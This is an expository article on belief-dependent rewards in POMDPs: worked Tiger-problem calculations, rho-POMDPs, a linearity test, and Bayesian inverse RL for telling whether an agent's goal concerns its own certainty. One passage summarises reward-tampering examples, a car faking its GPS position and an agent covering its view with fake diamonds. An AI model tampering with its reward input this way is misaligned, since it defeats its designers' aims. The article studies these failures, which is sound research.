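# Belief-dependent rewards: testing whether a trained agent's goal concerns its own certainty or knowledge

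## Beliefs, partial observability and the three things a goal can be about

A belief-dependent reward is one that depends on the state of an agent's own knowledge. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a program, an animal or a person. Most theories of rational choice place the goal in the outside world (money, a warm room, a delivered parcel) and treat information as a means to it. But some agents may value information for itself. A scientist may want to know how something works even if the answer has no practical use, and engineers have built software that earns a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for encountering something new. When a trained agent spends effort finding things out, an observer cannot immediately tell whether it wants the knowledge itself or something the knowledge helps it get.

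### Acting without seeing the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation o instead of the state itself, and an observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of that observation after action a has led to state s′.

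Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the model from operations research to problems in artificial intelligence. Their opening example is a robot with a map of an office building and poor sensors. It may be almost sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it kept only its best guess, it would lose track of its uncertainty, which is its reason to go and read a sign on the wall. So the agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state given everything the agent has seen and done. A correctly computed belief contains all the information that the agent's history provides about the present state, so the agent can forget the history and keep only the belief.

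After action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief b to b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The new probability of s′ is the chance that the action brought the world to s′, multiplied by the chance of the observation in s′, and divided by whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

The Tiger problem, from the same paper, is small enough to work through by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is +10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens either door, the problem resets, with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

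The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. It listens and hears the tiger on the left. The probability of that sound is 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right. Multiplying each by the prior gives 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, and dividing the first product by their sum gives a new belief of 0.85. If a second sound also comes from the left, the products are 0.7225 and 0.0225, and the belief rises to about 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right, the products are equal and the belief returns to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more sounds the agent has heard from one side than from the other.

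An agent can also update its belief from its own movements and from what it fails to observe. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is lost in a corridor of four cells that all look alike except the third, which is the goal. It starts out believing it is equally likely to be in the first, second or fourth cell. It tries to step east twice, with a 90% chance of success each time, and never sees the goal. The probability it assigns to being in the fourth cell rises from 0.333 to 0.736.

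A POMDP agent does not know the state, so it cannot compute its reward from it. It plans with the reward averaged over its belief, ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) still uses this formula. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that it looks odd, as though the agent were rewarded just for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so the average is the true expected reward. If the agent assigns probability b to the tiger being on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 110b − 100, which is −45 at b = 0.5, −6.5 at 0.85 and about +6.7 at 0.97.

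### Entropy, and why information is useful anyway

The entropy of a belief, H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) ln b(s), measures how uncertain it is, in nats when the logarithm is natural. Certainty has entropy 0 and a fair coin has entropy 0.693. As the Tiger agent's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.85 to 0.97, its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.423 to 0.135, and each fall is the information gain of that sound. A single observation can also raise entropy, as the contradicting second sound does, but listening lowers it on average over what the agent may hear. At a belief of 0.85, the expected gain from one more listen is about 0.145 nats.

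The Tiger agent's reward does not depend on entropy, and every listen carries a small penalty. Still, the best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. Reaching a lead of two takes about 2.7 listens on average, and opening the door is then worth 6.7, so each round yields about +4, compared with −45 for a blind guess. When Kaelbling and colleagues lower the accuracy of listening to 65%, the agent must wait for a lead of five. An agent can therefore look as if it values knowledge for its own sake when its goal concerns only the doors and the tiger.

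This is the instrumental value of information, and it requires no special formalism. An agent with very uncertain beliefs expects less reward because it cannot fit its action to the state, so it makes sense to gather information whenever the expected improvement exceeds the reward given up to get it. The textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control* gives an umbrella example in which acting on a forecast is worth 77 units and acting on certain knowledge of the weather is worth 91, so perfect information adds 14 units, and no sensor can add more. The value of information is never negative, since the agent can ignore what it learns, and it is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned.

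The first property goes back to a proof that I. J. Good published in 1967. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and turns to the proof's presuppositions. One is that utility depends on the act and the state of the world, with no term for what the agent knows. Someone who would pay not to learn how a film ends has a utility that includes such a term, so free information can harm them.

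### One keeper, three goals

Suppose the keeper of a building has a stove and a wall dial that shows the temperature, but he has some reason to distrust the dial. If he wants the room to be warm, he has a world-state reward, which depends on the room's actual temperature whether or not he knows it. If he wants the dial to read "warm", he has an observation reward. If he wants to be sure of the temperature, and is as content with a room he is sure is cold as with one he is sure is warm, he has a belief-dependent reward. The simplest version of this is minus the entropy of his belief about the temperature.

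| Situation | Keeper's probability of "warm" | Wants the room warm | Wants the dial to read warm | Wants to be sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room warm, sound dial reads warm | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | −0.135 |
| Room cold, sound dial reads cold | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | −0.135 |
| Room cold, keeper holds a candle under the dial, which reads warm | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.693 |
| Room warm, dial reads cold and the keeper knows it is broken | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.693 |

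The three men usually behave alike. All of them look at the dial, the first to decide whether to light the stove, the second because he cares about the reading itself, and the third because he wants to be sure of the temperature. Their behavior can differ when they have unusual options. Given a candle, the second man may warm the dial and let the fire go out. Given a second thermometer, the third will use it even if the stove has no fuel and nobody can do anything about the cold.

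*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a failure in which an agent corrupts the input to its reward function. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. In the paper's toy grid world, an agent is rewarded for the diamonds it observes in a goal area, and it earns the most reward by sticking fake diamonds over its own field of view. One remedy, which the paper credits to Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the underlying state and use observations only to keep that belief accurate.

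Hibbard's proposal is called "belief-based reward", which can be confusing. The reward takes the belief as its input, but a designer would use it to reward the agent for believing, on good evidence, that the diamonds are there, so the goal still concerns diamonds. The third keeper's reward, by contrast, does not depend on what temperature he believes it is. Drawing this distinction in general, for a POMDP whose reward may be any function of the belief (a rho-POMDP), takes some mathematics.

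### Goals over internal states

The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives a broader classification. It assumes a boundary between an agent and its environment, which separates four kinds of thing: environment states, observations, the agent's internal states, and actions. A utility function can be defined over any of them.

Goals over environmental states are the familiar kind. The essay's examples are a paperclip maximizer and utilitarians who place no value on themselves. A bot that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality has a goal over observations, as does a game-playing agent that values seeing the score. "Meditation bot", which cares only about inner peace, has a goal over internal states, and so do people who value only their own pleasure. Twitch-bot, which just wants to twitch, has a goal over actions, and so do deontologists. A goal can also combine these types,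 as when a person values both the state of the world and their own happiness.

The essay remarks that "very few 'natural' agents" have goals about their internal states, and says the same about goals over actions. It offers no count or argument for either claim, so both are informed hunches. They are a reasonable basis for starting with low odds that a trained agent has such a goal, but not odds of zero, particularly as the essay's own list of internal-state agents includes some humans, and its mixed cases include many more.

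A belief is one kind of internal state. When the essay translates a POMDP into its own framework, the set of internal states becomes the set of probability distributions over the environment's states, and the function that turns an observation into a new internal state becomes the Bayesian update. In a neural network, the belief need not be an explicit list of probabilities. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the internal state of a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, can serve as the belief.

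Not every internal state is a belief. Inner peace, for example, is not a probability distribution. Feeling sure also differs from being sure, since a keeper who took a pill that made him feel confident would change an internal state without learning anything. A belief in the POMDP sense is the probability that the evidence supports, so an agent rewarded for low entropy in its belief has to find evidence or make the world more predictable.

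These distinctions break down for simple devices. A real thermostat, as the essay points out, has one internal state for each sensor reading, so describing it as caring about its observations is exactly as simple as describing it as caring about its internal states. The keeper differs from his thermostat because he remembers, doubts and can consult a second instrument. The third kind of goal, which concerns beliefs, is distinct from a goal about observations because two people looking at the same dial can hold different beliefs.

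### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Suppose someone watches the keeper and tries to work out what he wants. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) formalises this task as finding the reward that best explains observed behaviour, given a model of the environment. Researchers have begun to study trained AI systems this way. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends using IRL to study language models trained with human feedback, because the reward function such a model has learned is opaque.

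Behaviour alone does not fix the answer. For any optimal behaviour there are infinitely many reward functions that explain it, as Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, and a reward of zero everywhere explains anything. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, responded by asking for a probability distribution over rewards in place of a single winner. Their method has a prior P(R), which states how plausible each reward is before any evidence. It has a likelihood, which states how probable the observed choices D would be if R were the agent's reward. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior:

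P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(c Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q(s, b))

The product runs over the observed pairs of state and action, and the sum runs over every action b open to the agent. If R is the agent's reward, Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that chooses by this rule is Boltzmann-rational. It takes better actions more often, so it makes small mistakes more often than large ones. c expresses confidence in the agent's competence. At c = 0 the agent picks at random, and at large c it rarely errs.

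The formula's result depends on the hypothesis class, the set of rewards that R can stand for. The Tiger problem shows how a class that is too small can mislead an observer. An agent has heard the tiger twice on the left, so it assigns probability 0.97 to the tiger being there. It has one choice left before the game ends, and it listens again. This agent wants certainty, and its reward is minus the entropy of its belief after the choice. The observer considers only the standard payoffs, with prior probability 0.99, and a version in which the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 1,000 instead of 100, with prior probability 0.01. With c = 1 and the standard payoffs, opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7 and listening −1, so the probability of a third listen is about 0.0005. Under the harsher payoffs, opening that door is worth about −20, so the agent would almost certainly listen. The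 posterior probability of the harsher payoffs is therefore 96%, and the observer wrongly concludes that the agent listened to avoid a larger penalty.

If he moves 0.01 of his prior from the standard payoffs to the certainty reward, the same single choice raises its posterior probability to 31%, with 66% for the fear of tigers and 3% for the standard payoffs. One choice does not decide between the certainty reward and the fear of tigers, but further choices can now favour the certainty reward, which is the correct answer. No choice could raise its probability while its prior was zero, because the posterior is proportional to the prior. More data would only have sharpened the choice among wrong answers, since the probabilities of the rewards he included always sum to 1, however badly they all fit.

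The standard methods build in this exclusion. Ramachandran and Amir define rewards as functions of the state alone, partly to avoid overfitting. When the tiger is on the left, an agent that wants certainty receives a reward of −0.693 if it has heard nothing and −0.135 if it has heard two sounds. The state is the same in both cases, so no function of the state alone can return both numbers. Some later methods restricted rewards further. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes earlier sampling algorithms for assuming a reward linear in hand-made features of the state, which it calls "a very restrictive class of functions".

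Inferring a wider class of rewards from behaviour requires changing the data as well as the rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers rewards that depend on more than the current state. It defines a new space of rewards, adds the history to the record of the expert's behaviour and modifies the search for the most probable reward. For rewards over beliefs, the record must similarly pair each action with what the agent believed when it acted. That belief depends on the agent's own model of its world, which the observer may not know either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats both that model and the reward as only partly inferable from behaviour.

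## Which rewards over beliefs are a separate hypothesis

An observer who wants to allow for goals about knowledge has to decide which functions of the agent's belief to add to the hypothesis class. Some of them are ordinary goals in a different notation. The keeper who wants a warm room plans using the probability he assigns to "warm" as his reward. That probability is a function of his belief, but his goal concerns the room. The keeper who wants to be sure uses minus the entropy of the same belief instead. A short calculation distinguishes the two cases for any proposed reward.

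### The rho-POMDP

*A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduced the rho-POMDP for tasks in which the agent's job is to find something out. An ordinary POMDP can express some of these tasks. In medical diagnosis, for example, a designer can add a final action in which the doctor names a disease, and reward it if the name is right. Surveillance has no such final action. Another example in the paper is an agent that must learn where an object is hidden. It can succeed without seeing the object, by searching every place but one. The object has not moved, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot reflect that the agent now knows where it is.

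A rho-POMDP keeps the states, actions, observations and probabilities of a POMDP and replaces R(s, a) with ρ(b, a), which may be any function of the belief and the action. The agent maximises the expected sum of ρ over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best total it can expect with n steps left follows from the best total with n − 1 steps left:

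Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₙ₋₁(b′) ]

The usual choice for the reward ρ is the negative entropy of the agent's belief. Another is the distance between that belief and one that treats all states as equally likely. Designers can also add a penalty for uncertainty to ordinary costs, such as the price of a medical test. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) puts expected free energy, the quantity that agents minimise in the theory of active inference, into the same framework.

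Araya-López and colleagues anticipate the objection that information is always a means, so a well-defined problem should state its purpose. They answer that designers often separate looking for information from using it, because they do not know what the search will find. Satsangi, Whiteson and Spaan (2015), in *An Analysis of Piecewise-Linear and Convex Value Functions for Active Perception POMDPs*, add that in surveillance a human outside the model usually decides what to do about a suspicious event. Both answers explain why a designer might want a belief-dependent reward. The agent's goal still concerns its own belief, even if the designer wants the information for another purpose, such as catching burglars.

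### The linearity test

Suppose a proposed reward ρ is really a world-state reward R averaged over the belief. Then two steps settle what R must be:

If ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) for every belief b, then R(s, a) equals ρ(b, a) when the agent is certain of s, because the sum then reduces to that one term.

The reward for any uncertain belief must therefore be the average of the rewards at certainty, weighted by that belief's probabilities. If even one belief has a different reward, no R can account for the rewards.

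A reward that passes this test is linear in the belief and adds nothing to the hypothesis class, while one that fails differs from every world-state reward over the same states and actions. Molloy (2026) uses the same condition in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* to distinguish ordinary POMDPs from other rho-POMDPs.

When there are two states, the probability p of state 1 describes the whole belief. The table shows the test applied to a reward equal to p and to one equal to minus the entropy.

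| p | Reward p | Average of its payments at certainty | Minus entropy | Average of its payments at certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.423 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.423 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward p is equivalent to a world-state reward that gives 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, because the two match at every belief. Minus the entropy is 0 when the agent is certain of either state. The only world-state reward that matches it at both certainties is 0 in every state, and an agent with that reward would have no preferences. Adding a constant to ρ does not affect the result, because adding the same constant to the reward in each state raises the average by that constant at every belief.

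Some researchers also let ρ depend on the next belief, so that it can reward information gain. To test such a reward, one first averages it over the possible next observations. For an agent that listens in the Tiger problem, the expected gain is 0.270 nats at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or p = 1, so information gain also fails the test.

The test works even if the observer never sees the agent certain of anything. With two states, any three beliefs are enough. For the Tiger agent, let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. A linear reward that gives −0.423 at p = 0.15 and at p = 0.85 must also give −0.423 at p = 0.5, where minus the entropy is −0.693. Two beliefs are too few. If the observer has seen the agent only at p = 0.5 and p = 0.85, a world-state reward of −0.31 when the tiger is on the left and −1.08 when it is on the right matches the certainty reward at both beliefs. The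 observer could then mistake a wish to be sure for a wish that the tiger be on the left. With n states, the observer needs at least n + 1 beliefs.

The test compares reward functions, but two different functions can lead to the same behaviour, for example when they differ by potential-based shaping, which adds a term that cancels over time. Allowing any function of the belief as a reward also makes the hypothesis too broad. Take any rule that picks an action for each belief, and let ρ(b, a) be 1 when a is the action that the rule picks and 0 otherwise. Following the rule is then the only optimal behaviour. A hypothesis that allows every ρ is therefore compatible with anything the agent does, so it predicts nothing. A useful hypothesis has to name a particular ρ, such as minus the entropy, or a small family of them.

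### Convex rewards

To test a hypothesis about an agent's reward, an observer has to work out how an agent with that reward would act. Most algorithms for ordinary POMDPs do this using the shape of the value function, V(b). When the Tiger agent has one choice left and assigns probability b to the tiger being on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 110b − 100, opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110b and listening is worth −1. Each value is a straight line in b, and the agent takes the action whose line is highest, so it listens when b is between 0.1 and 0.9. The highest line at each belief forms a valley with a flat floor. This shape is convex, meaning that a straight segment between any two of its points never passes below it. With more choices left there are more lines, one for each plan worth considering, and the shape is still convex.

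Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function of a rho-POMDP is convex whenever ρ and the starting function V₀ are convex. The difficult part is the product Pr(o | a, b) V(b′), since both factors change with b. Let w be the updated belief before normalization, so that its total |w| is the probability of the observation and b′ = w/|w|. The product is then |w| V(w/|w|), and w is linear in b.

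Now mix two such vectors, w = αx + (1 − α)y. The belief w/|w| is an average of x/|x| and y/|y|, with weights α|x|/|w| and (1 − α)|y|/|w|. Because V is convex, V(w/|w|) is at most the same average of V(x/|x|) and V(y/|y|). Multiplying both sides by |w| gives

|w| V(w/|w|) ≤ α |x| V(x/|x|) + (1 − α) |y| V(y/|y|)

so the product is convex as well. Summing over observations, adding a convex ρ and taking the best action all preserve convexity, and the argument repeats for each further step.

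An observation splits the agent's belief into several possible new beliefs whose average is the belief it would have held without the observation. If the value function is convex, the average value of the new beliefs is at least the value of the old one. An agent with a convex reward and a correct model therefore never gives up reward to avoid free information. This extends Good's result to negative entropy, a convex reward that Good's proof did not cover. The person who would pay not to learn how a film ends must have a reward that is not convex. A world-state reward can't explain this person either, because it is linear in the belief and therefore convex.

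Algorithms for POMDPs work with linear functions, so Araya-López and colleagues approximate minus the entropy, which is a smooth curve, with tangents. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so the maximum of many tangents approximates the curve from below. The tangent that touches minus the entropy at belief q is Σₛ b(s) ln q(s). The curve becomes infinitely steep as any probability approaches zero, which their error bound has to account for, but the error still shrinks to zero as the points of contact become denser. The error in the value function is at most the error in ρ divided by 1 − γ. The number of lines that each planning step has to handle grows in proportion to the number of tangents. The 2010 paper contains proofs but no experiments.

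The error matters when inferring a reward because it enters the Boltzmann likelihood through exp(cQ). If tangents make every Q too low by at most E, the computed probability of a single choice can be wrong by a factor of up to exp(cE). With two states and tangents at p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, the error in ρ is largest at certainty, at 0.357. For γ = 0.95, E can then be as large as 7.1, and at c = 1 the factor could exceed 1,200, which would outweigh most evidence. With 99 tangents, at p = 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99, the factor is at most 1.22 for the same γ and c.

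For small problems, an observer can avoid the approximation by starting from the agent's current belief and applying the recursion for Vₙ to every action and observation for a few steps. This works for any ρ. The convex shape is necessary only for a solution that covers every possible belief at once.

### Prediction actions

The linearity test holds the agent's actions fixed. With extra actions, an ordinary reward can create the same incentives as a belief-dependent one. Spaan and colleagues proposed the POMDP with information rewards, or POMDP-IR, in which the agent predicts the hidden state at every step alongside its normal action. The prediction does not affect the world or later observations. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, which is a world-state reward over the enlarged set of actions. An agent that makes the best prediction at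 belief b expects to earn maxₛ b(s), the probability of the most likely state. It therefore expects to earn more when its belief is more concentrated, even though the reward depends only on the hidden state and the prediction.

Satsangi and colleagues proved in 2015 that this model is equivalent to a rho-POMDP whose reward is the highest of a finite set of lines. To convert a rho-POMDP into this model, they turn each line into a prediction action whose reward in each state is the line's height at certainty of that state. To convert back, they turn each prediction into a line. Since a prediction has no later effects, the agent should always make the one with the highest expected reward under its current belief, and that expected reward equals ρ(b). The rest of the calculation is the same in both models, so every policy has the same value in both.

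Their example uses the two tangents at 0.3 and 0.7. The agent predicts state 1 or state 2, and its reward is ln 0.7 = −0.357 for a correct prediction and ln 0.3 = −1.204 for a wrong one. (The paper gives the latter as −1.12, apparently by mistake.) At p = 0.5 the agent's expected reward is −0.780, while the negative entropy is −0.693. At p = 0.7, where the tangent touches the curve, both are −0.611.

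With a richer set of predictions, the match is exact. Suppose the agent announces a probability distribution q and receives reward ln q(s), where s is the true state. Its expected reward is Σₛ b(s) ln q(s), which is the tangent at q. The best announcement is its own belief, q = b, which gives an expected reward of exactly minus the entropy. So the certainty reward becomes a world-state reward for an agent that can announce its beliefs, even though no world-state reward over the original actions can equal it.

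Because of this equivalence, any POMDP solver can compute the behaviour. Satsangi and colleagues also point out that choosing a prediction requires no lookahead, so the larger set of actions doesn't slow the planner down too much. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) uses the equivalence to plan which cameras to switch on in a shopping mall.

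The equivalence makes it harder to tell what an agent wants. An agent rewarded for certainty and an agent rewarded for correct predictions at every step will choose the same cameras if the two rewards correspond, so their camera choices alone cannot distinguish them. But the second explanation requires the agent to have made predictions that something scored. If the agent never had such an output, the prediction actions are only a mathematical device and the reward is still a function of the belief. If it did, its interest in the cameras may have been only a means to correct predictions.

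A prediction reward may also match a given belief-dependent reward only loosely. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) bound the gap between negative entropy and a reward of 1 for a correct prediction, after shifting by a constant to align the two. With n possible states, the gap is at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1. For two states this bound is 0.31, while entropy ranges from 0 to 0.69. For 100 states it is 3.62, while entropy ranges from 0 to 4.61, so the guarantee is weak for large problems.

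The two rewards can rank beliefs in opposite orders. Between the beliefs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), an agent rewarded for correct guesses chooses the first, because its best guess is right 60% of the time instead of 50%. An agent rewarded for low entropy chooses the second, which has an entropy of 0.693 instead of 0.950. The paper still uses the approximation in practice. It trains one neural network to choose sensors and another to predict the hidden variable, so the system never has to calculate a belief, but it needs training data labelled with the right answers.

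### Rewards over whole histories

The distinction also weakens if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Given a starting belief and a model of the world, that history determines the agent's belief. So for any ρ, the reward over histories R(h, a) = ρ(b(h), a) has the same value at every step and makes the same behaviour optimal. Araya-López and colleagues mention storing the whole history in the state but reject it because the number of histories grows too quickly. After 20 listens, the Tiger agent could have heard any of 1,048,576 sequences of sounds, but these lead to only 21 different beliefs.

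The equivalence depends on the agent's model staying the same. Suppose the Tiger agent has heard the tiger twice on the left, and an engineer replaces its model with one in which listening is right 65% of the time instead of 85%. The agent's belief that the tiger is on the left falls from 0.97 to 0.78. A reward for certainty would fall from −0.135 to −0.533, while a reward over histories written for the old model would stay at −0.135. If the agent had instead learned from experience that its hearing was poor, that experience would be part of its history, and the two rewards would still agree.

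Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) studies the related problem of an agent whose reward depends on things it does not perceive. In one of her examples, Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to save someone in Africa from malaria and will probably never see the result. Kosoy argues that a reward should not depend on differences that no experiment could detect, because an agent could never learn to pursue such a reward. She therefore defines rewards over "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies the probabilities of all future observations for every course of action, so two situations that would look the same under every possible experiment are the same state. The term is unrelated to wanting something as a means.

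She gives two definitions of a reward over such states and proves them equivalent. In the first, the reward is a continuous function that is affine: a probabilistic mixture of two states earns the weighted average of their separate rewards. In the second, the reward is the expected payoff of an experiment that is certain to end, where the payoff is bounded and depends on what happened during the experiment. Every reward of the first type can therefore be estimated without bias by some experiment. She also bounds how much an agent loses while it learns the environment.

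Kosoy's theorem does not turn belief-dependent rewards into world-state rewards. It requires that a mixture of beliefs earn the average of their rewards, which is the linearity test again, and negative entropy fails it. In another of her examples, a machine that wants paperclips can make them inside a closed box, but opening the shutter to look inside ruins them, so it keeps the shutter closed most of the time. A machine that wanted to know what was in the box would have a reason to open the shutter even if that ruined the paperclips.

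Belief-dependent rewards belong to a wider class that Kosoy calls semi-instrumental, in which the reward depends on the agent's history as well as the present state. She notes that for any policy and any prior, some semi-instrumental reward makes the policy optimal. This is a good reason not to use rewards over histories as the hypothesis class, even though they include every belief-dependent reward. An observer who allowed all of them could explain any behaviour, and only the prior could favour one explanation over another.

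### Rewards that are not convex

The convex theory doesn't cover some plausible goals. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, give the example of an agent that gathers information about some variables while learning as little as possible about confidential ones, as a medical system might. Rewards for uncertainty, such as entropy, are usually concave, so a straight segment between two points on the reward curve lies below the curve, and tangents lie above it.

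In *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions* (2018), Fehr, Buffet and colleagues replaced convexity with Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz-continuous if its value changes by no more than a fixed constant times the distance between two beliefs. The value at one belief therefore sets upper and lower limits on the value at every nearby belief, and a planner can narrow those limits by calculating the value at more beliefs. Fehr and colleagues showed that a Lipschitz reward gives a Lipschitz value function when the agent plans for a finite number of steps. For tasks with no end, according to Molloy, their constants are finite only when γ is below 0.5. An agent with such a γ gives a reward three steps away less than an eighth of the weight of an immediate one, so the result has little bearing on agents that plan far ahead.

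Molloy's paper obtains finite Lipschitz constants for every γ below 1. It works with the vector w before division by its total, as in the proof of convexity above, which removes the product that made the earlier constants grow. The resulting constant is at most the reward's constant divided by 1 − γ, which matches the known constant for ordinary POMDPs. The paper omits most of its proofs for lack of space. Negative entropy is not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near certainty, so a planner still has to approximate it with lines.

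Molloy tests the method on an agent that moves around a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around. Each move fails 20% of the time, and the agent sees only whether its cell is black or white. One version of the agent is rewarded for being sure which column it is in, and the other for being unsure. Over 100 steps, the certainty-seeking agent's best guess of its column was right 98.8 times on average, compared with 37.2 for the agent that avoided certainty and 83.8 for an agent that moved at random.

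The random agent's figure shows that an agent with no interest in its position will usually know it anyway in this grid. Accurate knowledge is therefore poor evidence that an agent wants it. The 37.2 is more informative, because guessing would be right one time in three and random movement does far better. Molloy's algorithm kept valid bounds on the value of the starting belief in these runs. He has not yet proved that it always will, or proved a minimum quality for the resulting policy.

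Thomas and colleagues avoid both conditions by planning from the current belief only. Their planners build a tree of possible futures and mostly explore the promising branches. Ordinary planners of this kind simulate one possible state at a time and average the rewards, which works because the reward is linear in the belief. This fails when ρ is nonlinear. A single simulated state counts as a certain belief with entropy 0, however uncertain the agent would really be, so the average entropy is also 0. One of their algorithms therefore calculates the exact belief at each point of the tree. It needs a complete model of the problem, and it converges to the right values for any bounded ρ. The other estimates each belief from a group of simulated states, which takes less computation on large problems, but the proof that it converges requires ρ to be continuous.

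That requirement excludes one of the paper's examples, a museum agent that receives a reward of 1 whenever its confidence about a visitor's location exceeds a chosen level, because the reward jumps at that threshold. An observer who suspects an agent of wanting to be "sure enough" should use the exact version if the problem is small enough.

These methods need a limited number of states and observations. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) extends them to problems in which positions and sensor readings vary continuously, as they do for a robot. Common ways of estimating entropy from simulated states take four times as much computation when the number of states doubles. Benchetrit and colleagues update the old estimate when a new state arrives instead of starting again, and they report that this reduces computation by several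 orders of magnitude. They also prove that the estimated beliefs improve the longer the planner runs.

These planners all aim to find the best action, but an observer using the Boltzmann model needs the value of every action the agent could have taken. A tree search spends little time on actions that look bad, so its estimates for them are rough, and those estimates matter most when the agent has done something surprising. The observer may have to force the search to try each first action equally often. The beliefs in the tree depend only on the agent's model and on what it does and sees, so an observer who builds a full tree for a small problem can reuse it for every candidate reward and recalculate only the rewards in it.

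## The main kinds of belief-dependent reward and what each makes an agent do

Testing for goals about knowledge requires a list of candidate rewards. Six kinds cover most of what researchers have proposed. In the table, b is the agent's belief about the hidden state, b̂ is its belief after it acts but before it sees the result, and b′ is its belief after it sees the result. The symbol m is its belief about the rules of the environment, s* is a state it would like to believe is the true one, and τ is a level of confidence such as 0.95.

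| Reward | Formula | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on entropy | −H(b) | Finds things out early, then keeps them from changing |
| Information gain about the state | H(b̂) − average of H(b′) | Looks where it expects to learn most, and welcomes new puzzles |
| Information gain about the rules | H(m) − average of H(m′) | Experiments, then loses interest once the rules are clear |
| Certainty threshold | 1 if any state has b(s) ≥ τ, otherwise 0 | Stops looking at τ, and may refuse free evidence |
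| Believing one thing | ln b(s*), or 1 if b(s*) ≥ τ | Avoids evidence, or stops while the evidence is favourable |
| Staying uncertain | H(b) | Looks away |

All six fail the linearity test, so none of them can be rewritten as a reward on world states. Some developers train language models with a self-certainty signal, which is related to the entropy penalty.

### Being certain and becoming certain

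An entropy penalty rewards an agent for being certain at each step, while information gain rewards it for becoming more certain. Suppose an agent can read a sign that settles a fifty-fifty question, either now or ten steps from now. Without discounting, an agent rewarded for information gain earns 0.693 nats either way. An agent with an entropy penalty loses 0.693 for every step it waits, so it reads the sign at once. As long as the hidden state never changes, successive information gains add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, regardless of what happens in between.

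The difference grows when the agent can change the state. If each agent has a die, the one with the entropy penalty looks at it once and then leaves it alone, since another throw would only make it uncertain again. The agent rewarded for information gain can keep throwing the die and looking, and each look earns ln 6 = 1.79 nats. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "camping on a toy". It happens only if the designer measures the gain from b̂, the belief after the throw but before the look. If the designer measures the change in entropy from one step to the next, the throw gives −1.79 and the look gives +1.79, so the total reward is zero. An observer who adds "information gain" to the hypothesis class has to specify which measure it uses.

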